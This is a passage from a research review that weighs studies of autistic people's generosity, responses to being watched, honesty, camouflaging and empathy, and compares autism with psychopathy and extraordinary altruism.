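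One experiment is evidence against the ideas that autistic people are consistently fair and that they generally don't respond to other people. Klapwijk, Aghajani and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Fairness Decisions and Brain Responses After Expressed Emotions of Others*, studied 19 autistic and 19 non-autistic boys aged 15 to 19, all of whom had earlier chosen to keep six tokens out of ten. A week later the boys read what they believed were peers' reactions to that offer, then divided tokens with the same peers in a dictator game. Overall, the two groups were equally fair. But autistic boys chose the unfair option 72% of the time with peers who had reacted angrily and 48% of the time with peers who had reacted happily. The published averages imply that non-autistic boys chose it about 54% of the time with angry peers and 70% with happy ones. Klapwijk and colleagues had expected autistic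 boys to take less notice of the emotions, but they responded to them in the opposite way from non-autistic boys.

### Giving to people you don't find rewarding

The London result for strangers bears more directly on value robustness than the result for close friends. The social motivation hypothesis exempts close attachments, so it gives little reason to expect autistic adults to be less generous to the person they love most. If generosity depended closely on finding people rewarding, autistic adults should be less generous to strangers than non-autistic adults are, but in three samples they were more generous.

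This would be stronger evidence if everyone valued money equally. The LEAP brain scans suggest that autistic people may want money less, which would make giving it away a smaller sacrifice. A questionnaire about attitudes to money, like the one in London, might not detect this. But people who valued money less should give more of it to everybody, and the autistic adults in London were no more generous than others to the person closest to them. Their average angle of 39.6 degrees left plenty of room to be more generous.

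Part of the gap in donations may also reflect concern for reputation rather than concern for others. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have realised that the researchers could trace who gave what. Non-autistic participants may then have given more partly to look good, which seems to be a weaker motive for autistic people.

None of these studies measured how rewarding each participant found company. The closest they came was measuring social difficulty, and those results conflict. In the German study, participants who reported more difficulty with social skills and communication tended to be more generous, according to Mad in America. In the charity experiment, autistic participants with more social difficulty, as rated by clinicians, tended to give less to charities that help people ($r = -0.33$), but with only 16 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about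 −0.7 to 0.2.

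## Does being watched change how autistic people behave?

People tend to be more generous when someone is watching, presumably because they want approval. If approval is what keeps adults generous and honest, people who care less about it should behave worse, especially in private. Autistic adults seem to care less about impressing an observer when they give to charity. But they don't clearly behave worse when alone, and in one experiment they turned down tainted money more often than non-autistic people did. Many autistic people also work hard to control how others see them.

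Experiments with observers test whether approval maintains good conduct, not whether approval taught it. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation, the learner kept seeking its goal after the caregiver left because it had learned to reward itself. Likewise, an adult who behaves equally well alone and in company may have learned to do so from a parent's praise.

### Giving to UNICEF while someone watches

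In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (2011), Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues tested 10 autistic and 11 non-autistic adults. According to The Transmitter's *Peer pressure*, each participant received $45 and answered 50 requests to give some of it to UNICEF. One request might cost the participant $4 and bring UNICEF $16, while another might cost $16 and bring UNICEF $4. Participants knew that one request, chosen at random, would count. They did the task both alone and with an observer, who supposedly had to write down their choices because of a computer error.

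When alone, autistic participants gave only slightly less than non-autistic participants. This gap was much smaller than the one Lin and colleagues found for charities that help people. Being watched made non-autistic participants accept more requests and answer faster, and it had the largest effect on those who had given least. Autistic participants gave no more when watched and, if anything, a little less.

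To check whether the autistic participants had ignored the observer, Izuma and colleagues added an attention task in which participants clicked whenever an X appeared on the screen. Both groups did better on this task when watched, which means the autistic participants had noticed the observer and were affected by being watched.

Izuma and colleagues concluded that autistic people "lack the ability to take into consideration what others think of them". Ralph Adolphs, who led the research, told Caltech that this seemed "completely lacking". The experiment doesn't justify so strong a claim. To give more because of an observer, a person has to notice the observer, realise that the observer will form an opinion, and care about that opinion. The attention task shows only that autistic participants noticed the observer. They would have behaved the same way if they had known what the observer would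 think but hadn't cared.

Some people don't respond to an audience because they are already doing what they think is right. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial people*, cite recent studies in which people with a strong tendency to help others did not change their behaviour when observed. That probably doesn't explain the UNICEF result, since the autistic participants were no more generous to begin with. Still, a missing audience effect alone doesn't show whether someone's values are weak or strong.

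### Unable or uninterested?

An early study of flattery in children suggested that motivation matters. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012), children rated some pictures, and an experimenter later said that she had drawn one of them. Non-autistic children then raised their rating of her picture, but autistic children did not. Chevallier and colleagues attributed this to reduced social motivation, but it could also be honesty, because a child who thinks the picture is mediocre has to lie to flatter her.

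In *Reputation Management*, Cage, Pellicano and colleagues (2013) tested the claim of inability more directly by giving participants a reason to care what the observer thought. They asked 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults to give money to a charity and to another person, both alone and while someone watched. For half of each group, the observer was the person receiving the money and could later give money back. For the other half, the observer only watched the procedure.

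Autistic adults again gave no more to charity when watched. But when the observer could repay them, they gave that observer significantly more when watched than when alone. They also reported knowing that their behaviour could affect the observer. Someone unable to consider other people's opinions would have had no reason to give more when watched, so that inability can't fully explain why being watched didn't increase their donations to charity.

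The increase was smaller in autistic adults than in non-autistic adults. The researchers suggested that autistic people may find a good reputation less rewarding, or may not expect others to return a favour. The second could be a reasonable lesson from experience. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* (Cage, Bird and Pellicano, 2016) cites evidence that non-autistic children often don't return autistic children's friendship and may ignore them in the playground. Only about ten adults from each group were in the condition with repayment, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

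Giving to someone who can repay you is also partly an investment. The result shows that autistic adults can use another person's opinion to get something they want, but not that they enjoy being well thought of. That enjoyment matters more for the question of values, because it could motivate good conduct when there is nothing else to gain. Autistic adults were indifferent to the observer in the charity task, which suggests, though only indirectly, that on average they enjoy being well thought of less.

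The 2016 study tested 33 autistic and 33 non-autistic children aged 7 to 14 in an invented online world called Verden. In one game, a child met 20 unknown players, received 10 points each time and decided how many to give away. Another child watched half of these decisions and wrote them down. Neither group gave more points when watched, and the autistic children gave fewer. Those with more autistic traits tended to show a larger drop. Cage, Bird and Pellicano suggest that these children may have found being watched unpleasant.

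Some autistic children did protect their reputation when the risk was obvious. Autistic and non-autistic children tested a computer game, learned that they had come first or eighth out of ten, and chose whether to save their position where other players could see it. Nearly all of them saved it when they came first. When they came eighth, 45% of autistic children and 62.5% of non-autistic children chose not to save it, but the difference between the groups wasn't reliable.

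In a separate sharing game, the autistic children who kept their eighth place private offered an average of 4.7 points out of 10, while those who let others see it offered 6.1. If concern for reputation made these children generous, we would expect the opposite. But the researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis of only 31 children. The autistic children in this study also reported wanting friends as much as the other children did, so they may not have had reduced social reward.

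Being watched affects autistic people in other ways. *Brain mechanisms of social signalling in live social interactions* describes an experiment where adults copied the order in which someone moved blocks. Both autistic and non-autistic adults lifted the blocks higher when watched, although nobody had asked them to and it slowed them down. *I see you, you see me* (Freeth and Morgan, 2023), a review of research on social presence, found that the effects of being watched are less consistent in autistic people, but that at least some respond much as non-autistic people do.

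Anxiety could hide an audience effect or create one. About 30% of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people react more strongly to an audience, according to the review *Audience effects*. Suppose half of a group finds an observer upsetting and gives less, while the other half wants to impress the observer and gives more. The group's average wouldn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that being watched affected nobody. Averages from 10 people can't rule out that opposite reactions cancelled out in this way.

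### Money from a group that kills street animals

People give up nothing when they decline to show off to an observer. An experiment in Brazil tested whether people would give up money to avoid doing something wrong. *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Hu, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 19 autistic and 28 non-autistic participants aged 14 to 25. The autistic participants were about two years younger on average, which the analysis took into account.

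Each participant lay in a brain scanner and considered 256 offers. In half, accepting meant losing money so that a children's education charity would receive some. In the other half, accepting earned the participant money but also sent money to a group called "No Dogs and Cats", which aims to clean the streets by exterminating stray animals. The participant's gain or loss ranged from 1 to 8 Brazilian reais, and the organisation received from 4 to 32. If the participant refused, nobody gained or lost anything. At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random and carried it out.

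Participants made half of the choices in private and half in public. Before the scan, they met a person who would sit in the control room and watch the public choices. On the screen, a picture of eyes marked public choices and a padlock marked private ones.

Autistic participants refused more than 85% of the offers that would have helped the bad cause, a higher rate than among non-autistic participants. The difference was clearest in private, where autistic participants' odds of refusing were 64 times as high, though this estimate is very imprecise (the interval runs from about 3 to 1,300). Both groups mostly refused. The coefficients in Hu and colleagues' regression imply that the median non-autistic participant refused about 93% of the private offers, while the median autistic participant refused nearly all of them. The autistic group's average was lower than its median, presumably because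 a few people accepted often. Much of the gap between the groups probably comes from a minority of non-autistic participants who frequently took the money.

The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they gave to the children's charity. Autistic participants accepted about 60% of those offers.

Being watched had a small effect on non-autistic participants and no detectable effect on autistic participants. Across both kinds of offer, an audience multiplied the odds of making the moral choice by 1.16 in the non-autistic group and by 0.93 in the autistic group, though 0.93 wasn't reliably different from 1. If someone made the moral choice 70% of the time in private, a multiplier of 1.16 would raise that to about 73% in public, and 0.93 would lower it to between 68% and 69%.

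In this third experiment, too, autistic participants showed no reliable sign of behaving more morally when watched, though many of them had almost no room to improve on refusals. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in thinking about other people's thoughts, could be used to distinguish public from private choices about equally well in both groups. This is some evidence that the autistic participants noticed they were being watched, but the region may only have responded to the different pictures on the screen.

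### What the computational model adds

Hu and colleagues compared eight formulas for how participants might weigh an offer. Leaving out the effect of the audience, the formula that best predicted choices about the bad cause was

$$SV = \alpha M_S + \beta M_O$$

Here $SV$ is the subjective value of accepting, $M_S$ is the participant's gain and $M_O$ is the amount that goes to the bad cause. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how much the participant likes or dislikes these two amounts. Refusing has a value of zero, so the participant will tend to refuse any offer with a negative value.

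In the non-autistic group, the average weights were $\alpha = 0.90$ on the participant's gain and $\beta = -4.87$ on the bad cause's gain. In the autistic group, they were $\alpha = -9.27$ and $\beta = -11.52$. Suppose an offer gives 5 reais to the participant and 8 to the bad cause. With the non-autistic averages, accepting is worth $0.90 \times 5 - 4.87 \times 8$, or about −34. With the autistic averages, it is worth about −139. If the participant's gain rises from 5 to 8 reais, the value of accepting rises slightly to about −32 with the non-autistic averages, but falls to about −166 with the autistic ones. On this model, a larger personal gain made autistic participants less willing to accept, as if they found a larger bribe more insulting.

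This may read too much into the formula. If someone refuses every offer, many different pairs of weights fit the choices equally well, as long as the total is always well below zero. Such a person may dislike tainted money more as the amount grows, or may simply refuse to help the bad cause whatever the amounts. None of the eight formulas included a fixed penalty for helping the bad cause, which would have been the simplest way to represent the second explanation. The model therefore can't show that autistic participants weighed the amounts differently rather than ignoring them.

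The model is more informative about the charity offers, because participants accepted some and refused others. In these choices, the groups were similar in how much weight they gave to their own losses and in how much they gave to the charity's gains. This makes it less likely that autistic participants turned down tainted money because they cared little about money, a possibility raised by the LEAP brain scans.

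### Rigid or principled?

Hu and colleagues describe the autistic participants as "more inflexible when following a moral rule" even when breaking it would benefit them. An early version of the paper also said that they suffer "an undue concern" about ill-gotten gains, but the final version changed this to an increased concern. In autistic participants, the brain region whose activity differed between public and private choices showed a less clear difference between the charity and the bad cause. The researchers treat this as a possible cause of the difference in behaviour. This explanation is odd because the autistic participants' refusals depended on the distinction between the charity and the bad cause at least as much as anyone's.

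An autistic writer on the website NeuroClastic objected that the researchers had treated a virtue as a symptom. The writer argued that the autistic participants had shown integrity, while the non-autistic participants had underestimated the harm and put profit before their principles. Autistic people, the writer said, "don't care too much, they care correctly". The writer also connected the result to work, where people who won't go along with wrongdoing may lose their jobs.

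The writer is right that "undue" is a moral judgment, and nothing in the experiment shows that turning down a dollar or two rather than fund the killing of animals is excessive. But the article exaggerates when it says that non-autistic people often took the money in private but not in public. The regression implies that a non-autistic participant in the middle of the group refused about 93% of these offers in private and about 96% in public.

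Much of the disagreement is about how to evaluate the behaviour, not what caused it. A person of integrity and a person who follows rules rigidly would both refuse a bribe of any size, producing the same 128 refusals.

The data count against a general habit of repeating one answer. Hu and colleagues point out that autistic participants were fairly flexible about the charity, accepting some offers and refusing others. They had excluded a twentieth autistic participant, who refused every offer, including those that would have helped the charity. So if autistic participants were following a rule, it was about helping a bad cause.

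It is less clear whether the autistic participants also disliked the cause more. After the scan, participants rated how much they liked each organisation from 0 to 10, and the bad cause averaged 0.0 in the autistic group and 0.3 in the non-autistic group. Hu and colleagues take the lack of a reliable difference to mean that dislike can't explain the refusals. But every autistic participant gave the lowest possible score, so the scale couldn't measure any stronger dislike, and some of them may have refused because they cared more about stray dogs.

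A better test would make the rule conflict with the animals' welfare. Suppose that accepting an offer sends 4 reais to the group that kills strays and 100 to a shelter that rescues them. Someone who mainly cares what happens to the animals should be tempted to accept, while someone whose rule is never to help the group should refuse. The researchers could also raise the participant's own gain, since no one gave up more than 8 reais (about $1.60) by refusing.

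The dispute matters less for value robustness than it might seem, because rigid rule-following and concern for animals would both work without an audience. If approval were the main thing that stopped people from taking tainted money, participants who didn't respond to an audience should have taken more of it in private, but they took less.

### Lies for oneself, for a friend and for a team

Autistic people do lie, although some people think they can't or never do, and the refusal to flatter might seem to support that view. In *Exploring Lie Frequency and Emotional Experiences of Deceptive Decision Making*, Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues (2025) asked 56 autistic and 58 non-autistic students at Lancaster University how often they lied. Autistic students reported an average of 1.8 lies in the past 24 hours and non-autistic students 2.2, but the difference wasn't reliable. *Autistic adults'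 inclination to lie in everyday situations* (2023) had also found no significant difference on a questionnaire. In a computer game described in *The Brunswik Lens Model*, autistic adults were as likely as others to deceive to win a prize, and they learned how to do it faster.

The Lancaster students also said whether they would lie in 12 imagined situations, four for each kind of beneficiary. The results below are averages of the published figures.

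| Who would benefit from the lie | Autistic students who would lie | Non-autistic students who would lie |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 25% | 25% |
| Another person | 65% | 73% |
| A group one belongs to | 25% | 40% |

Only the difference for groups was statistically reliable, and it appeared in all four situations, including a pub quiz and a sports game. Blackhurst and colleagues suggest that autistic people spend less time in groups, so they have less experience of situations where members expect each other to lie. They also wonder whether autistic students imagined the other members as non-autistic and felt less connected to them. A third possibility is that autistic people value loyalty slightly less, as some of the moral foundations studies found.

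The equal figures for selfish lies are more relevant to the role of approval. If people avoided such lies mainly to keep others' approval, those who cared less about approval should tell more of them. The autistic students didn't say they would. They were also about as willing as the others to lie in a situation involving a new hat (62.5% against 62.1%), which suggests that autistic children's refusal to flatter doesn't always last.

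Autistic students found lying harder than non-autistic students did, felt guiltier about it and thought others were less likely to believe them. Their guilt averaged 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.3 for non-autistic students. The greater guilt could come from a stronger moral objection to lying, or from expecting to get caught. People who have heard all their lives that autistic people can't lie may also underrate their own ability to do it.

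Self-reports of lying are hard to trust, since a practised liar can lie on the questionnaire. The imagined situations were also a poor guide to everyday behaviour. The number of situations in which students said they would lie correlated only weakly with how often they said they lied in general ($r = 0.18$), and the correlation wasn't statistically significant. The results are enough to reject the idea that autistic people never lie, but they are much weaker evidence about what holds someone back when a real lie would benefit them.

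### Hiding autism

Autistic people lie about as often as everyone else, even though they find it difficult and unpleasant. Blackhurst and colleagues suggest that some do it to fit in, for example by misrepresenting their hobbies or preferences. This is part of what researchers call camouflaging, which means hiding one's autistic traits and trying to pass as non-autistic. *Autistic Traits and Camouflaging*, a 2026 meta-analysis, lists other examples, such as forcing eye contact, preparing a script for a conversation, pretending to share other people's interests and holding back movements that help with sensory stress. According to *Autistic adults’ inclination to lie in everyday situations*, some autistic adults describe camouflaging as similar to deception.

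Blackhurst and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 70% of autistic adults said they consistently camouflaged in social situations. Camouflaging is very hard to reconcile with the claim that autistic people can't consider what others think of them, because someone who rehearses small talk before a party is thinking in detail about other people's opinions.

It also shows that many autistic people care about those opinions, though not necessarily because they enjoy approval. The meta-analysis reports that autistic people mostly camouflage because of pressure to fit in and to avoid discrimination and bullying, whereas other people usually manage impressions to get ahead. The systematic review *Consolidating a framework of autistic camouflaging strategies* quotes one person who held back comments that others might not welcome: "I remain silent when I might otherwise have spoken". Zhuang,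 Bougoure and colleagues (2024), in *Examining an integrated path model of psychological and sociocultural predictors of camouflaging*, surveyed 225 autistic adults about such pressures, including fear of negative judgment, perceived stigma and their culture's emphasis on conformity.

Someone can fear disapproval without enjoying approval. A schoolgirl, for example, may not enjoy her classmates' praise but still dread their laughter. If she cared only about avoiding ridicule, she would have little reason to give more in the UNICEF experiment, where someone who gave nothing could expect at worst a stranger's mild disapproval. But she might spend every lunch hour imitating how the other girls talk. That would explain how autistic people can seem indifferent to their reputation in a laboratory and preoccupied with it at school or work.

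Other researchers attribute camouflaging to a stronger wish for company. *Differently different?*, a commentary on autism in women, argues that people who keep camouflaging despite the harm to their mental health must have a powerful motive, and connects this with the need to belong. Some people may well camouflage because they want friends, but people also endure a lot to avoid bullying, so persistence alone doesn't show which motive is stronger.

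Either motive weakens the argument for value robustness. If disapproval still hurts autistic people, they have kept at least part of the social drive that might restrain their behaviour. A child could learn not to hit others because a parent's anger hurts, even if the parent's praise meant little. The experiments with observers mainly tested whether people will do more good to gain credit, and the desire for credit may be the part of social reward that matters least for values.

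The participants in the two kinds of research also differed. Eight of the 10 autistic participants in the UNICEF experiment were men, according to NEJM Clinician's summary, and Hu and colleagues recruited 16 male and 4 female autistic participants. Most of the autistic students at Lancaster were women, and autistic women report more camouflaging than autistic men. Researchers could partly settle this by giving the UNICEF task to autistic adults who camouflage a lot and others who rarely do. If only the first group gave more when watched, the original result would apply to some autistic people but not others. If neither group did, camouflaging would look more like self-protection than a wish to be admired.

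## How does autism differ from psychopathy in concern for others?

Autistic people and people high in psychopathy can both seem cold, but apparently for different reasons. Autistic people tend to have trouble knowing what someone else feels, though most care once they know. People high in psychopathy can usually tell what someone else feels but care much less. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, boldness and poor self-control. Nero and colleagues estimate that 1% to 5% of people have these traits to a clinically significant degree.

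The comparison is useful because the pull of other people has several parts, and values may depend on some of them more than on others. If psychopathic people's values go wrong and autistic people's mostly don't, the difference between the two conditions should offer a clue to what values need. The obvious candidate is concern for other people's distress, as opposed to pleasure in their company. On average, the two conditions compare roughly like this:

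| | Autistic people | People high in psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in company | Somewhat lower | Probably lower |
| Response to approval | Weaker | Mixed |
| Affective empathy | More distress, somewhat less concern | Much lower |
| Cognitive empathy | Lower | Mostly ordinary |

### Company and approval

Psychopathic people probably take less pleasure in company as well as lacking concern for others, which makes the contrast with autism less clear. Nero and colleagues cite research that links psychopathy to a weaker wish for closeness. It's hard to say which group enjoys company less, because none of the 36 studies reviewed in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups on this.

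One study in the review recorded the brain responses of 31 adults from the general population to social and non-social feedback. People with more autistic traits responded less to social feedback and about as usual to non-social feedback. People with more antisocial traits responded less to both. Those with more of the interpersonal traits of psychopathy, such as manipulativeness, had ordinary responses to positive feedback but unusual ones to negative feedback. If that holds up in a larger sample, people with these interpersonal traits may enjoy praise as much as anyone but be little affected by blame. Liking approval would then do little by itself to make a person decent.

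### Boys who don't know and boys who don't care

The best-known direct comparison is *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010), which gave the same tasks to 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Of these, 21 were autistic, 21 had psychopathic tendencies (serious conduct problems and callousness), 23 had conduct problems without callousness, and 31 had none of these and served as a comparison group.

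The boys imagined hurting another boy, either in retaliation or to get something they wanted, and rated how much they would care about various consequences. When the aggression was for gain, boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less about the victim's feelings than the comparison boys did, and more about being the boss. They also expected to feel less bad about their own behaviour than the autistic boys did. In the retaliation stories, they cared less than the comparison boys about being punished. The autistic boys cared about victims to a similar degree as the comparison boys. So did boys who had conduct problems without callousness, so conduct problems alone don't imply indifference to victims.

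The stories stated the victim's feelings outright, so they were a fair test of whether autistic boys care about a victim's distress, but not of whether the boys would notice it in the playground.

Jones and colleagues tested the boys' understanding of other minds by showing them cartoons of two triangles that seemed to trick or coax each other, then scoring how well they described the triangles' intentions. Comparison boys averaged 13.8, boys with psychopathic tendencies 12.3 and autistic boys 11.2. Only the autistic boys scored reliably below the comparison group. But the boys with psychopathic tendencies were about 0.6 standard deviations below it, and a study of this size could easily miss a difference that large. Some other studies in Maguire and colleagues' review found that callous children were worse at understanding others. So the evidence that callous boys care less is stronger than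 the evidence that they understand others as well as other boys do.

A German study of 192 boys, also included in the review, found a similar difference. Boys with both conduct disorder and callous traits had less affective empathy than every other group, while autistic boys had difficulty with cognitive empathy.

People can also seem unresponsive for different reasons, as a study of 97 university students shows. Many people yawn when they see someone else yawn, which psychologists treat as a simple form of catching another person's state. According to Maguire and colleagues' summary of *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults*, students with more psychopathic traits caught fewer yawns and itches, regardless of where they looked. Students with more autistic traits caught fewer yawns but not fewer itches, and this was related to how little they looked at the eyes.

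The difference seems to extend to moral judgment. In another study in the review, researchers screened 828 students and selected those with the highest and lowest scores for autistic or psychopathic traits, about 20 in each group. Students high in psychopathic traits judged misdemeanours less harshly than students low in them, while students high and low in autistic traits did not differ in how harshly they judged. Few of these students would qualify for either diagnosis, though.

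### Do autistic people feel less concern?

Affective empathy includes both empathic concern, or sympathy, and personal distress, as when someone at the scene of an accident panics and has to leave. Researchers often summarise the contrast between autism and psychopathy by saying that affective empathy is intact in autism, which is too simple because it doesn't separate the two.

*Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective* (Song, Nie and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 studies with 2,095 autistic and 2,869 non-autistic people. It analyzed these feelings separately, and distinguished questionnaires about how people usually react from tasks that measure a reaction on the spot. The differences below are in $g$, which is nearly the same as $d$ but corrects for small samples.

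| Component | Autistic people's average | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy, questionnaires | lower | 1.03 | 0.86 to 1.20 |
| Cognitive empathy, tasks | lower | 0.62 | 0.47 to 0.77 |
| Empathic concern, questionnaires | lower | 0.51 | 0.36 to 0.66 |
| Empathic concern, tasks | lower | 0.43 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| Personal distress and shared feeling, questionnaires | higher | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.84 |
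| Shared feeling, tasks | no reliable difference | 0.22 | −0.10 to 0.55 |

Autistic people report less concern on average, with about a 64% chance that a random non-autistic person scores higher than a random autistic one. The gap is half the size of the one for cognitive empathy. Song and colleagues note that a researcher who adds concern and distress together can miss it, because autistic people's higher distress cancels out their lower concern. They also describe the higher distress as a superior ability to share feelings, which seems generous, because a person can be overwhelmed by someone's crying without feeling what that person feels.

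The idea that concern for others is intact in autism has persisted partly because of small studies. *Who cares?*, by Rogers, Dziobek and colleagues, compared 21 adults with Asperger syndrome (an older diagnosis, now part of autism) with 21 other adults. Other researchers cite it as evidence that affective empathy is not reduced. But the study's scores, as listed by Song and colleagues, show a gap in concern of about 0.5, the same as in their whole meta-analysis. A study with 21 people in each group has only about a one in three chance of detecting a gap of that size.

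The questionnaires may still exaggerate the gap. In *Dissociation of Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Adults with Asperger Syndrome*, Dziobek, Rogers and colleagues (2007) gave 17 adults with Asperger syndrome and 18 others a questionnaire and a new test. In the test, participants looked at photographs of people, worked out what each person was feeling and rated how much concern they felt for that person. The adults with Asperger syndrome were worse at working out the feelings but felt just as much concern (6.3 against 6.2). On the questionnaire, however, they rated themselves as clearly less concerned than the others did (16.0 against 19.7) and reported nearly twice as much personal distress.

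Both results could be right. Questionnaires measure how often people say they feel sympathy in everyday life, which depends partly on how often they notice that someone needs it. Showing them a photograph of a crying woman mostly removes that problem. Autistic people who have heard for years that they lack empathy may also underrate themselves on questionnaires. But participants can easily guess that they ought to feel sorry for a crying woman, so the photographs may understate a real difference.

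The finding that autistic people show less concern on tasks comes largely from studies of children. In Song and colleagues' analysis, the gap shrank by 0.018 for each year added to participants' average age, so we'd expect it to be 0.36 smaller in a group 20 years older. Three of the 11 studies tested children of about two, whose concern researchers have to judge from behaviour. A toddler who doesn't look at a hurt adult's face may seem not to care. Concern may also develop late in autistic children, but we can't tell from this comparison because the younger and older groups did different tasks.

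Later studies mostly agree that there is a difference, and some help explain it. *Empathy and Autism* used a questionnaire, the Perth Empathy Scale, to measure separately how much people share others' good and bad feelings. Autistic people reported sharing good feelings much less than non-autistic people did ($g = 1.03$) and bad feelings moderately less ($g = 0.51$). This pattern fits reduced social reward better than callousness. Someone may feel little excitement at a friend's promotion and still be upset when the friend falls ill. Autistic people also varied more in how much they shared either kind of feeling, so the averages describe many of them poorly.

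*Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* tested 34 autistic and 33 non-autistic people with short descriptions of emotional situations. Participants rated how they would feel in each situation, how a friend or stranger would feel, and how they would feel on that person's behalf. Autistic participants scored lower on empathy for both friends and strangers, and a statistical analysis traced this to their own lower emotional reactivity. But the researchers scored the ratings against typical average answers. A man who would be relieved if a party were cancelled, and expects his friend to be relieved too, would get a low empathy score on a story about a cancelled party even if he cares a great deal about his friend.

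Alexithymia is another possible explanation. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* describes evidence that differences in empathy come from alexithymia rather than autism itself. But alexithymia probably can't account for the whole gap in concern. It is about 45 percentage points more common in autistic people, so to produce an average gap of 0.51 by itself, it would have to lower a person's concern by $0.51 / 0.45$, or about 1.1 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect.

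### What psychopathic people would give up for others

Nero and colleagues measured how much people high in psychopathy value other people's welfare, using the social discounting task that researchers have also given to autistic adults. They recruited participants through a charity's website about psychopathy, where visitors can take a screening test. The high-psychopathy group was 288 adults who scored in the top 5% for their gender, and the comparison group was 427 adults with lower scores.

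Each participant named real people at seven social distances, from the closest person to a stranger. For each person, they chose nine times between splitting \$150 equally and keeping a sum for themselves, which ranged from \$75 to \$155. Splitting the money therefore meant giving up at most \$80.

Generosity fell much more steeply with distance in the high-psychopathy group ($d = 0.91$). A random member of that group has about a 74% chance of discounting others more steeply than a random member of the comparison group. After adjustment for age, gender, income and a test of reasoning, the groups' average $\log k$ differed by 1.56. If these are natural logarithms, the typical $k$ was about 4.8 times as high in the high-psychopathy group. With $k$ raised by that much, someone who would otherwise give up \$57 for the closest person, \$30 for someone at distance 20 and \$10 for a stranger would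 still give up \$48 for the closest person, but only \$10 and \$2 for the other two.

The screening test has three subscales, for boldness, meanness and disinhibition. When Nero and colleagues put all three into one analysis, only meanness predicted steeper discounting. People who were fearless or impulsive, but no meaner than average, were not reliably less generous. The finding is partly circular, since the meanness subscale more or less measures whether a person cares about others. But it is evidence against the idea that psychopathic people are ungenerous because they are reckless.

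Steep discounting explains little of the harm these people do. In the high-psychopathy group, 86% said they had committed at least one crime, compared with 42% of the comparison group, and 42% said they had committed an assault, compared with 6%. Discounting accounted for only about 4% of the difference between the groups in antisocial behaviour. When the researchers treated psychopathy as a continuous scale, discounting accounted for no reliable share. Refusing to share money with a stranger is very different from hitting one, and the task may measure little of what stops people from doing harm.

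The money was also imaginary. Nero and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this made no difference to discounting, but callous people might care either more or less about seeming selfish when no real money is involved. The participants had sought out a website about psychopathy, which many psychopathic people would never do. Not all of them would count as psychopaths by a clinician's standards, either. Interviewers assessed 44 of them, and their average score was 14.3 on a scale where clinicians have used 18 as the cut-off.

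### Kidney donors at the other end

*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* applied the same discounting formula to people who had taken serious risks for others. The 217 altruists who did the task included people who had donated a kidney, part of their liver or bone marrow, worked for organisations such as Doctors Without Borders, or won medals for rescuing people. The researchers compared them with 58 other adults.

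Aid workers, liver donors, people who had given a kidney to a specific person and people who had given one to a stranger all discounted others less steeply than the comparison group. Among those who had given a kidney to a stranger, $\log k$ was lower by 1.33, so their typical $k$ was about a quarter of the comparison group's. The other two groups, rescuers and marrow donors, did not differ reliably. The researchers see this as support for a "caring continuum", with psychopathy at one end and extraordinary altruism at the other.

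Altruists were not especially outgoing, although members of the public expected them to be. If pleasure in company were the main source of unselfishness, we would expect people who give kidneys to strangers to be unusually sociable, though extraversion is only a rough measure of that pleasure. The altruists didn't report unusually high empathic concern either, which is a bigger problem for the rival view that unselfishness comes mainly from concern for others. They may have understated their concern out of modesty, since they also scored high on honesty-humility and tend to say in interviews that anyone would have done the same. If modesty can lower altruists' scores for concern, we should be careful about using questionnaires to judge autistic people's concern.

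Autism doesn't fit neatly on this continuum. In Britain, Germany and Japan, autistic adults discounted distant people less steeply than others did, which puts them slightly towards the altruists' end, though the American studies suggest the opposite. Four of the groups of altruists reported less personal distress than the comparison group, while autistic people report more. This makes sense if distress interferes with helping, since a person who is overwhelmed by a burning car is less likely to pull someone out of it, however much they care.

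Nobody has given the task to autistic people, psychopathic people and altruists in the same study, so we can't put their scores on one scale. The German task was the most similar to Nero and colleagues', but the participants differed in country, age and how researchers recruited them. High psychopathy goes with less generosity to distant people and autism doesn't clearly do so, but the size of the difference between the two conditions is unknown.

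### People who are both autistic and callous

Autism and psychopathy can occur in the same person. Maguire and colleagues describe a study of 642 pairs of twins in which most of the genetic influences on psychopathic tendencies were separate from those on autistic traits. An autistic person who is also callous seems to have two conditions (a "double hit") rather than an extreme form of autism.

The share of autistic people with pronounced callous traits is very uncertain. In one of the reviewed studies, 22% of 211 autistic adolescents scored above a cut-off that should identify the top 6% of the general population. In another, which used a different questionnaire, 51% of 92 participants did. But among 83 autistic adults with intellectual disabilities, nobody scored above the cut-off.

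The high figures are probably inflated. Nobody has validated these questionnaires for autistic people, and an observer who sees little expression on a boy's face may conclude that he feels little. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, teachers rated the autistic boys as more callous than the comparison boys (26.8 against 20.0), but the autistic boys said they cared about victims as much as the comparison boys did. In the study where 51% scored above the cut-off, only 17% of those high scorers had conduct problems, not reliably more than the 9% among the rest.

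The most informative study of this group, from 2006, tested 28 autistic boys at a residential school for autistic pupils with violent or otherwise difficult behaviour. It compared boys with many psychopathic traits to those with few. The boys with many such traits were worse at distinguishing moral from conventional wrongs and at recognising sadness. A boy's callousness had little to do with the severity of his autism or how well he understood other minds.

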